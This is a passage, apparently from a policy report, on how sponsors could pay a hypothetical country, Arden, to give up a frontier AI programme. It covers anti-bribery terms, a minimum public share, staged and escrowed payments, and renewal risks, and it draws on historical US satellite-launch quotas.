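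As with research grants, how much frontier skill an AI developer keeps depends on its new work. It would keep far more by training models for the joint project than by running foreign models for hospitals.

### Bribery and the public's share

Secretly paying a minister for a signature is bribery, whereas a published contract with a company that other firms could have won is ordinary industrial policy, even if it is meant to win political support. The agreement with Ukraine made this distinction by prohibiting payments to officials to win launch business. Sponsors of an AI agreement could go further by publishing every contract and its price, and by banning ministers and negotiators from working for any recipient for several years.

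Openness does not make a package fair, because sponsors can buy a government that favours insiders for less than its programme is worth to the country. A minimum public share would help. The public loses nothing if its part of the package is worth at least as much as its part of the programme, or in the notation used earlier

(1 − *s*)*B* ≥ *V* − *R*

Arden's public must receive at least $600 million. The package gives it $950 million, or 71 percent of the total.

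The agreement should guarantee the public an amount as well as a percentage. If the sponsors cut the whole package to $800 million, the public's 71 percent would be $568 million, which is too little. Someone also has to estimate the programme's true value and the insiders' part of it. An auditor or finance ministry would be a better judge than the insiders, who will want a low total once they have decided to sell. It could use the government's own earlier estimate if it had no better one. By that estimate, the public is owed $900 million, which the package also covers.

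Paying a company to stop doing something dangerous may be the only way to get an agreement, because the company's allies would try to block a ban. Some voters will object that the government could simply ban the activity, and a ban would indeed be cheaper and set a clearer example.

### When a sponsor stops paying

Arden would give up its programme at the start and receive its benefits over ten years, during which the sponsors' politicians could change their minds. After the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the US Congress banned satellite exports to China for launch on Chinese rockets. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton waived the ban for 20 launches, but by 2000 political opposition had put further launches on hold. In 1999, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on whether Russia's quota had achieved its purpose (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 106-177*). Such reviews can stop payments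 that are not working, but they also make every promise less valuable to the country receiving it.

Firms in the sponsoring country can come to defend the payments. American rocket makers, including Lockheed Martin and Orbital Sciences, at first opposed guaranteeing foreign competitors a place in the market. Lockheed later sold launches on Russian rockets and asked the Senate to lift the quota. Orbital later hired Yuzhmash to build the first stage of its Antares rocket, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An American AI company that earned money from Arden's telecoms company might similarly lobby Congress to maintain the access. But the firm would want the sales to continue even if Arden was cheating.

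Sponsors could also deposit a year or two of payments with a neutral body, which would release the money if inspectors confirmed that Arden was complying. A legislature could still refuse to fund the next deposit, but Arden would have time to respond.

Staged payments protect the sponsors too. Ukraine agreed to spread its launches over the life of the agreement, so it always had future business to lose. But if Arden received its benefits in ten equal parts, after eight years it would have only $268 million left to lose, perhaps less than it could earn by restarting its programme. A larger final payment would keep the incentive to comply strong for longer.

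Sponsors should also plan for the agreement's expiry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand, and that the end date would give interested groups a chance to influence the renewal decision. It recommends four months' notice for any country that withdraws. Sponsors should pay at the end of each period and withhold at least four months of payments, so that no country could collect money for restraint while preparing to leave. Insiders whose contracts ended on the same day as the agreement would have a strong reason to campaign for renewal, unless they had already found better work. Sponsors could use this incentive by letting contracts run slightly past the renewal date and cancelling the remainder if the country left.
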